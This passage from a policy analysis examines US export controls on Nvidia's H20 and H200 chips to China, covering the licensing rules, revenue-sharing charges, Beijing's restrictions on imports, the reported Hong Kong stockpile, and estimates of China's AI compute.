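The 2,700 figure depends on which number format is used to measure the H20's speed. The 200-petaflop threshold applies to ordinary 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic. The institute instead used the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that takes up 32 bits but keeps only about as many significant digits as a 16-bit number. The H20 performs 74 trillion operations a second in TF32 and 44 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Using the slower speed raises the limit to about 4,500 chips per site and cuts the number of sites to about 290.

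The change only slightly weakens the argument about the order, because a company with 1.3 million chips would still find it awkward to build 290 small data centres. It weakens the two examples of past violations much more.

The first is Tencent. The institute calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its model Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and judged it more likely that the company had used a larger cluster. By the same calculation, training on 4,500 chips would have taken roughly two to five months, an ordinary length for a training run. For comparison, the institute's main text lists four months for training DeepSeek's V3, but its appendix lists under two, as DeepSeek itself reported. The evidence that Tencent trained on H20s at all comes largely from its public code, which includes instructions only for fine-tuning.

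The second example is DeepSeek, which reported using 2,048 H800s for V3. An H800 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the cluster reached about 137 petaflops, well below the threshold. The claim that it "likely" broke the rule holds only if TF32 counts as single precision.

For the rule to apply, the chips must also fit within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute estimated that 2,700 H20s, with four eight-chip servers per rack, would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. At two servers per rack, 4,500 chips would take up about 51,000 cubic feet. An operator who spaced servers that way could build a hall of any size without reaching the threshold in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

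The institute expected large clusters because training works best on thousands of closely linked chips, but it worried about the H20 mainly because the chip is good at inference, which doesn't need large clusters. Ant Group, for example, served DeepSeek-R1 from separate groups of 8 and 16 H20s. BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing "system", and a hall full of small groups working on different requests may not count as one system.

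Fragmented computing is also common in China. Somala quotes an Alibaba Cloud researcher who observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are really disconnected chips in different places. This observation is weaker evidence about the companies behind the $16 billion order, because they train large models and have the engineers to run large clusters.

At least some of the 1.3 million chips were therefore very likely to go into a cluster over the limit, but the size of the order isn't enough to determine which chips would, or whether most would. Proving a violation would have required evidence about particular data centres. BIS didn't need to prove one, because it can require a licence based on an unacceptable risk.

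### The licence requirement of April 2025

The US government blocked the H20 on 9 April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to export it. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed for investors on 15 April, reports that the requirement covered exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under an arms embargo, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

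The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Bandwidth was a new criterion, since the published thresholds measured processing power and density. If the government had restricted only the H20, Nvidia could have sold a slightly slower processor with the same memory, but under the April terms that chip would also have needed a licence. The wording Nvidia disclosed gives no numbers, so it is unclear how far below the H20 a chip must be on each measure to avoid needing a licence. The government imposed the requirement through an instruction to Nvidia, not a regulation. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, came under the same restriction for its MI308, Fortune (2025) reported.

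The government's stated reason partly matched the institute's. In an editor's note, the institute wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia's filing mentions only a risk that the chips may be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one. The institute's campaign can't have prompted the decision, because its published report cites material the institute looked up on 15 April, six days after the government informed Nvidia of its decision.

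The news surprised many people. According to Data Center Dynamics, reports earlier that week had suggested that the administration had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. NPR published one of these reports on 9 April, the day the government informed Nvidia of the block.

Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused some of the materials. The charge measures the cost of goods Nvidia could no longer sell as planned, and the company's lost revenue was larger.

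### Why the government reversed itself in July

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Huang had met Trump a few days before. He had campaigned publicly against the export controls since the spring, and in Taipei in May he called them a failure that had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and encouraged Chinese rivals.

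The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He argued that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the decision to the trade deal over rare-earth magnets. China makes most of these magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and had restricted exports of them that April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 was a negotiating chip the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the sales would keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market.

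The fourth-best ranking is fair for training but understates the chip for inference, where it can beat the H100 on small models.

The argument about Huawei depends on whether it could have made enough chips to replace the H20s. Somala reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its Ascend 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. The Institute for Progress thought Huawei's stockpile of parts might be enough for about a million 910Cs in total, after which it would have to use worse technology. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s in a few months. So in 2025, Huawei would have replaced less than half of the H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell, and Chinese companies would have been short of chips.

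The argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, and a company that can't get them has to learn to use Huawei's. Nvidia complained in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers worldwide. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this claim, and production figures for a single year aren't enough to test it.

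The bargaining argument, by contrast, doesn't require the H20 to be harmless, since a government could believe the chips posed some risk and still think the magnets were worth it. Opponents objected that this treated a security control as something to trade. In late July, 20 former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision. They called it a strategic mistake and stressed that the H20 was built for inference, which was driving recent gains in AI.

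A licence system lets officials take a middle course by approving some buyers and refusing others. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) records that the government began reviewing applications in late July and that a "select number" of customers had received licences by 27 August. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia's annual report puts them in August. Nvidia's public accounts don't mention any BIS conditions meant to stop buyers from building supercomputers.

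### The 15% share

In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell these chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 obsolete. Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

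The two main legal objections are that the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on articles exported from a state, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system, bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The government might answer that the companies agreed to pay, or that the constitutional ban doesn't cover chips shipped from Taiwan.

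The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for services they use, but in 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports because the tax depended on the value of the cargo instead of the use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness, since it depends on the value of the sales. The White House press secretary said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement.

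A court would decide the question only if someone with the right to sue did so, and a company that had agreed to pay for its licences would have little reason to sue. Nvidia nevertheless warned in its August filing that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and benefit competitors who didn't have to pay. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had "expressed an expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation. By early 2026 Nvidia was describing the expectation as "15% or more", and there was still no regulation.

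Paying the Treasury 15% of the price also doesn't make an H20 less likely to end up in a Chinese supercomputer, the risk that prompted the April restriction. The payment makes more sense if officials had already decided that the chip was safe to sell, but then the legal basis for requiring a licence is harder to explain.

### Beijing's response

On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and a few days later it said in a published statement that they had no remote off switches or spyware either.

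The regulator published no technical evidence, but Americans had proposed tracking chips. The Institute for Progress recommended it in April, in the same report that called for a ban on the H20. In the method it favoured, servers at known places send a message to the chip and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The institute wrote that this could show which country a chip was in and would need no new hardware. A software update might therefore add the feature to chips already installed. That would give Chinese buyers a reason to be cautious about future updates, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

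In mid-August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from buying the H20, especially for government and national security work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior officials. The Chinese government probably also wanted to support domestic chipmakers. According to Nvidia's annual report, it encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed for China. By December IFP was describing the policy as a ban on H20 imports, "ostensibly" to promote domestic chips.

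The effect on production was quick. In late July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia had told Samsung, which supplied the chip's memory, and Amkor, which packaged it, to stop work. Nvidia said only that it constantly adjusted its supply chain to market conditions.

### How many H20s China received

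Nvidia's (2025) results show no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July, and about $650 million in sales to a customer elsewhere. Capital Brief reported that in late August Nvidia had still shipped nothing under the new licences, though Kress told investors that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if the political problems eased.

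The export restrictions didn't ease. Nvidia earned about $60 million in total from H20 sales under the licences, according to its annual report. The table's chip count for 2025 is that year's revenue divided by Epoch AI's average price, and the 2024 figure is the analysts' estimate.

| Period | H20 revenue from China | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over $12 billion | 1 million |
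| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 400,000 |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | none | none |
| Under the August 2025 licences, to early 2026 | about $60 million | 5,000 |

Five thousand chips are about 0.4% of the order that the Institute for Progress had tried to stop. They would run about 1,100 copies of an automated researcher, under the same assumptions that gave 290,000 for the whole order. The government's 15% share of the revenue would have been about $9 million.

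The July reversal therefore added almost nothing to China's inference compute, and Beijing was mostly responsible for that. The April restriction had a much larger effect, since it stopped about $10 billion of sales in the first two quarters. Nvidia concluded in its annual report that it could not make a competitive data-centre product for China that both governments would approve.

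## Why was the H200 allowed, and why did so few reach mainland China?

The Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H200 to China because it wanted a share of the revenue and hoped to keep Chinese developers on American technology. It also thought the United States could sell an older chip without losing its lead. Few H200s reached the mainland because Beijing, which had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, let only small numbers through. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping them.

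### From the B30A to the H200

Nvidia had asked to sell newer Blackwell chips in China, but according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the administration never granted any of those requests. In November 2025 it refused to allow the B30A, the half-size Blackwell chip designed for China. The H200 was in effect a compromise, with a TPP of 15,832, far below the B30A's roughly 27,000 but nearly seven times the H20's.

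On 8 December Trump announced on social media that he had told President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China", under conditions meant to protect national security. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) quotes the post and shows why Nvidia wanted the sales. China's share of the company's revenue had fallen from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. The law-firm digest JD Supra records that the terms also covered AMD's MI325X and that the government wanted a 25% fee, up from 15% for the H20.

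Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau press release that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", and that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

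Kessler's second point restates Lutnick's remark about addiction more politely. Engineers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials had come to believe the bans were speeding up China's own chip industry. They hoped to slow it by selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call this approach "strategic obsolescence" and name Huang and Sacks among its defenders.

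The H200 was less obsolete than that phrase suggests. Asianet Newsable cites a December 2025 count by the Institute for Progress, which found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on Hopper chips. The administration could reply that the important measure is the gap between China and American buyers, who had been moving to newer chips since early 2025.

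### What a seller has to certify

BIS posted its rule on 13 January 2026 and put it into effect two days later. The rule provides for case-by-case review of the H200 and other chips below set levels of processing power and memory bandwidth, provided they were already on sale in the United States. This condition excludes any new chip made only for China, as the H20 was.

The seller also has to keep within a limit on quantity. Nvidia may ship China and Macau at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts units in its introduction to the rule and total TPP in the legal text, which comes to the same thing for a single model of chip. The base is everything shipped since the chip went on sale, which for the H200 was in 2024, so less than two years of American purchases counted towards it when the rule took effect. CNAS's *Unpacking the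 H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and that 85% had gone to American users:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

That is the most China could buy. The limit would hardly grow, because American customers now mostly buy newer chips.

The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly promise this. The H200 and the Blackwell chips use the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging, and TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60% of the world's HBM, had sold out through 2026.

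This is a strong objection to making new H200s but a much weaker one to selling existing ones. ServerNews (2025), a Russian technology site, relayed a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Nvidia could therefore have supplied about four-fifths of what the limit allowed without new production at TSMC. It would have needed new production to supply more, and Chinese companies had ordered more than two million.

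Other conditions bar military users and weapons programmes from receiving the chips or renting time on them. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and secures its site. BIS also gets a list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

One condition covers models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. If the buyer rents out computing, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will share those models' weights (the trained parameters) with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba sells cloud computing and also publicly releases the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get the US agency's permission before publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

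Before export, an independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time and for any reason, which would suspend case-by-case review for the exporter until it found another.

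Trump imposed the 25% charge on 14 January as an import tariff, in a proclamation separate from the BIS rule. The tariff works because the rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. Chips sent to China straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, still face a presumption of denial. H200s therefore travel to the United States for testing, and the government collects the tariff when they arrive. CNAS suggests that this detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had made the 15% share of H20 revenue legally doubtful. An import tariff is easier to defend legally than a share of export revenue, though a court might still ask whether a tariff aimed at chips bound for China is in substance an export tax.

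### Is the policy coherent?

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the policy incoherent, with some justification. Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants to install H200s in Beijing gets case-by-case review, but the same company faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. Officials worried mainly about military use would be unlikely to prefer the location that is hardest for Americans to inspect. The best defence of the rule is that its quantity limit counts only chips shipped to China and Macau, so it would not cover sales to Chinese companies elsewhere.

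Selling a somewhat dangerous product in limited amounts isn't contradictory in itself, and governments do it with many goods. But the two aims here call for different quantities. Most Chinese developers need access to Nvidia chips if they are to stay dependent on CUDA, but protecting the American lead means selling few. BIS's limit of half of American purchases doesn't clearly serve either aim. As CNAS points out, the administration can also change the rule whenever it likes and approve exports above the threshold.

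CNAS also calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", but that description fits only the ones that apply after the chips leave the United States. BIS can check the quantity limit against Nvidia's shipping records, and the laboratory tests and the tariff both apply while the chips are still in the country.

### Concerns over the approved buyers

Washington approved H200 purchases by ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Financial Express (2026), which cites Reuters. Critics worried that others might also end up using the chips.

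The simplest risk is that a buyer in China resells the chips to another company. American inspectors are unlikely to notice, and front companies make resale even harder to detect. In late 2024, researchers found that Huawei, which was under American sanctions, had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B.

A buyer could also keep the chips and rent them out. BIS relies on the buyer to screen its cloud customers and report them accurately. CNAS considers this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations, so a company like Alibaba would have to obey Beijing even if that meant breaking a promise to an American supplier.

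In the third route, a company could train a model for its own purposes and then sell the model, or services built on it, to the Chinese military, which would need no access to the chips. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won multiple AI-related contracts from the People's Liberation Army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. This doesn't show that any of the ten approved buyers supplies the military, but it suggests that sorting companies into civilian and military ones won't work very well. CNAS notes that the Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, and has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

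CNAS proposes that BIS require the chips to verify their location, and says Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. Location checks would help against resale but wouldn't reveal who was using a chip remotely. They would also give Beijing a better argument for refusing the chips, since China's internet regulator cited American proposals for location tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

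### Why Beijing restricted the H200

Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent soon after Trump's announcement and asked how many H200s they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that the regulators were considering tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips. By mid-January, according to CNAS, customs authorities had reportedly told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and officials had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". There was also talk of exemptions for universities and research. China published no formal ban.

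CNAS compares this to 2021, when China restricted fertiliser exports through customs inspections, which officials could tighten or loosen without changing a law. The uncertainty also gave Beijing something to bargain with before the spring summit with Trump, and it helped Chinese chipmakers keep customers who might otherwise have waited for Nvidia's chips.

Wang and Delach examined how state media and commentators close to policymakers argued over the H200. Supporters of buying it argued that China had engineers and applications but lacked computing power, so models took longer to train and fewer people could use them. The newspaper *Securities Times* reported that chips such as the H100 and H200 were still preferred for training-heavy work.

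The arguments against buying were more varied:

- Washington could cut off the supply again. Companies that had built their systems around the H20 had discovered this in April 2025. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December that a temporary loosening couldn't repair the lack of trust.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers at the point when they needed large orders and experience of running their chips at scale. Domestic AI chips had already entered official procurement lists.
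- Foreign chips might contain surveillance functions or remote off switches. The accusation against the H20 had already made Nvidia's products hard to defend for sensitive uses.
- CUDA would tie the next generation of Chinese software to Nvidia. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had warned of this in July 2025 and called for a Chinese set of developer tools.

The last of these follows from the American case for the sales. If Huang and Sacks were right that the H200 would keep Chinese developers dependent, Beijing had good reason to refuse it. Sacks seems to have recognised the problem early. On the day BIS posted its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks was already describing China as "rejecting" the chip.

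Published commentary contains the reasons officials are willing to give, which may not be their only ones. Chinese companies said less in public, but their orders show that they wanted the H200. Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan ($214,000) for a board of eight H200s, which had roughly six times the processing power of an H20 board and cost only a quarter more than an H20 board had in China. ByteDance alone intended to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it.

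Beijing decided to ration H200 imports. Early in 2026 it authorised 400,000 of the chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies didn't place orders. On the US side, the State Department pushed for tighter terms in February, and a national security review held up the licences.

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This split makes sense because China's own chips are weaker at training. Under it, licensed H200s would mostly add to China's training and experiment compute, while Chinese chips would run the agents.

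### How many H200s arrived

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But deliveries were still minimal in mid-July, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first shipments in August.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published in early November, reported the most detailed figures. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. These figures come from a handful of anonymous people, two of whom gave the stockpile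 figure, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

The table values each figure at $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported in December 2025.

| What the figure counts | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders, December 2025 | over 2 million | over $54 billion |
| Most that BIS's limit allows, by CNAS's estimate | 850,000 | $23 billion |
| Nvidia's stock, December 2025 | 700,000 | $19 billion |
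| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | $16 billion |
| Beijing's authorisation for three companies, early 2026 | 400,000 | $11 billion |
| Beijing's likely total, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 | under $5.4 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | at most about 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Received by each of several companies, by November 2026 | 10,000 | $270 million |

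Prices inside China show how scarce the chips were. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for the eight-chip board, and the server's other parts can't explain most of the difference. The price would have dropped quickly if even a fraction of the chips in Hong Kong had crossed the border.

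Buyers also turned to a weaker product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China that quarter.

### How $2.4 billion fits with 600,000 chips

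At the price Nvidia planned to charge, its $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 H200s. It would pay for 600,000 only if each sold for $4,000, about a seventh of that price. The true number may be lower than 89,000, because the $2.4 billion covers every licensed Hopper product for data centres and Nvidia didn't say how much of it came from the H200.

The revenue does fit what reportedly reached the mainland. If five to nine companies received 10,000 chips each, the total was 50,000 to 90,000 chips, worth $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion. Nvidia would then not have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China. It can't have recorded them in earlier quarters either if deliveries were minimal until mid-July.

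The chips in Hong Kong may still have belonged to Nvidia, because a company normally records a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods. Or distributors and server makers may have bought them, with the revenue recorded under other countries. Of the 700,000 chips Nvidia had in stock in December 2025, about 100,000 were GH200s, which combine a graphics chip with a general-purpose processor. The other 600,000 match the number Reuters' sources gave for Hong Kong eleven months later, which is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence.

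The tariff is a problem for both explanations. Chips exported legally had to pass through the United States, where the tariff on 600,000 of them, priced at $27,000 each, would have been about $4 billion. Whoever owned them would have had to pay this before knowing whether Beijing would let the chips in, only a year after Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion of H20s. The sources may instead have counted chips that buyers had reserved but Nvidia hadn't shipped, or they may have been wrong. American customs records would settle the question. Until someone publishes them, the 600,000 figure is much less reliable than the $2.4 billion, which comes from Nvidia's accounts.

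### The halt of November 2026

On 17 November Colette Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. She said that Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter included none of these products. Nvidia's August forecast had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but the quarter it covered brought in $2.4 billion in such revenue.

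Nvidia most likely stopped shipping H200s because China would accept few of them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Reportedly, 600,000 chips were already stuck in Hong Kong, and further shipments would only have added to that number.

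American politics probably mattered too. The day before Kress spoke, BIS had issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and members of Congress from both parties were pressing Nvidia over its business in China. The company had also lost Huang, its main advocate for selling there. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November and that Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to navigate these issues "very carefully".

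Giving up the sales cost Nvidia little. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any data-centre sales to China. A year earlier, Huang had been fighting for a market that had once supplied a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

### The Shenzhen meeting and China's threatened countermeasures

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that both men spoke warmly but did not settle the dispute over chips. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries would cooperate more on AI and drug control. Xi said that disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve at once "should be managed constructively".

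Three days earlier, the new rule on remote use had strained an informal understanding between the two governments. Under this understanding, which The Business Times (2026) describes as part of their 2025 trade truce, Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of critical minerals from China. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures over the new rule.

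China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in the article, advised Beijing to keep negotiating and not to reimpose its controls on rare earths, because reimposing them would destroy the truce. The truce was to run until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

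Blocking the H200 would have been weak retaliation, because Beijing was already refusing most of the chips. It could gain more by accepting them. If the stockpile in Hong Kong exists and its owners hold valid licences for approved buyers, Chinese customs could let 600,000 H200s into the mainland without Nvidia shipping another chip.

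## How much would the sales change the balance of compute?

If Chinese customs released the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, the processing power inside China would rise by about a third. Selling everything the BIS rule allows would raise it by about half. The H200s that Nvidia sold under licence by late October 2026 raised it by 5% at most. All three percentages depend on how much processing power China already had, which nobody knows precisely.

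The usual unit for these estimates is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing power of one H100. An H200 counts as one H100e because its processor is just as fast, and an H20 counts as 0.15.

### Counting China's chips

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every AI chip that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented. The piece appeared before anyone had confirmed an H200 order.

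| Where the chips came from | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e are in China, not counting the rented chips, which stay in other countries. Zakaria compares his total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading designers had sold 20 million H100e worldwide. Chinese companies would then have the use of about 14% of that amount.

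The first and third rows come mostly from company accounts and shipment figures. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e, and Alibaba's chip unit was second with about 70,000. For smuggling, Zakaria used CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran a simulation for 2025, drawing each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. The median for 2025 was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, so the estimate probably misses other cases that haven't been reported.

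The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on banned Blackwell chips, but they can't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented elsewhere.

H100e is a poor unit for inference, as Zakaria acknowledges. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e. In the measurements discussed earlier, an H20 did roughly a third as much inference on large models as an H100. At that rate, China's H20s would equal 500,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth alone, they would equal 1.8 million. China's stock for running models is therefore larger than the table suggests, and H200 sales would add proportionally less to it.

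One reader of the article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit.

### Counting the work the chips do

A day later, in a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the same quantity from the other direction, by asking how many chips China would need for everything its AI systems do. He had not seen Zakaria's result.

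Corvino begins with inference, where the largest category is businesses using models through their own software. He estimated American companies' use, starting from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations had each used more than a trillion tokens, and guessed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much, or about 50,000 H100e. Recommendation systems for shopping and video take another 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial systems take 45,000, the estimate he trusts least. He thinks 300 million casual users sending a few short queries a day would need only about 1,000 H100e. His total for all inference is 237,000 H100e running continuously.

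Chips that serve customers are idle part of the time, so Corvino divides his estimate by 55% and gets 431,000 installed chips. For training, he starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, adds half again because he suspects underreporting, and scales the result up to cover about 20 organisations, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip works for four months a year at 80% utilisation, China needs 128,000 of them. That makes about 558,000 chips in all, which Corvino treats as a minimum.

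He then divides this number by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's fleet that is working at any given moment, to get the total. The result is 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's.

This last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. At an average moment, 237,000 chips are doing inference and about 34,000 are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, about half of Corvino's figure. His range of 10–30% for this step would give 0.9 to 2.7 million.

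The agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. If Zakaria's count is right, only about 10% of the chips available to Chinese companies are in use at any moment. That is possible if the fleet is growing fast and some chips are not yet installed, but it would be surprising in a country whose companies complain of a shortage. The demand count could also be too low. Beyond what he allowed each laboratory for tests and failed runs, Corvino set aside only 50 million chip-hours for research. At OpenAI, experiments seem to have used nine times as much compute as the final training runs.

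### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Without American sales, the compute China can add depends mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

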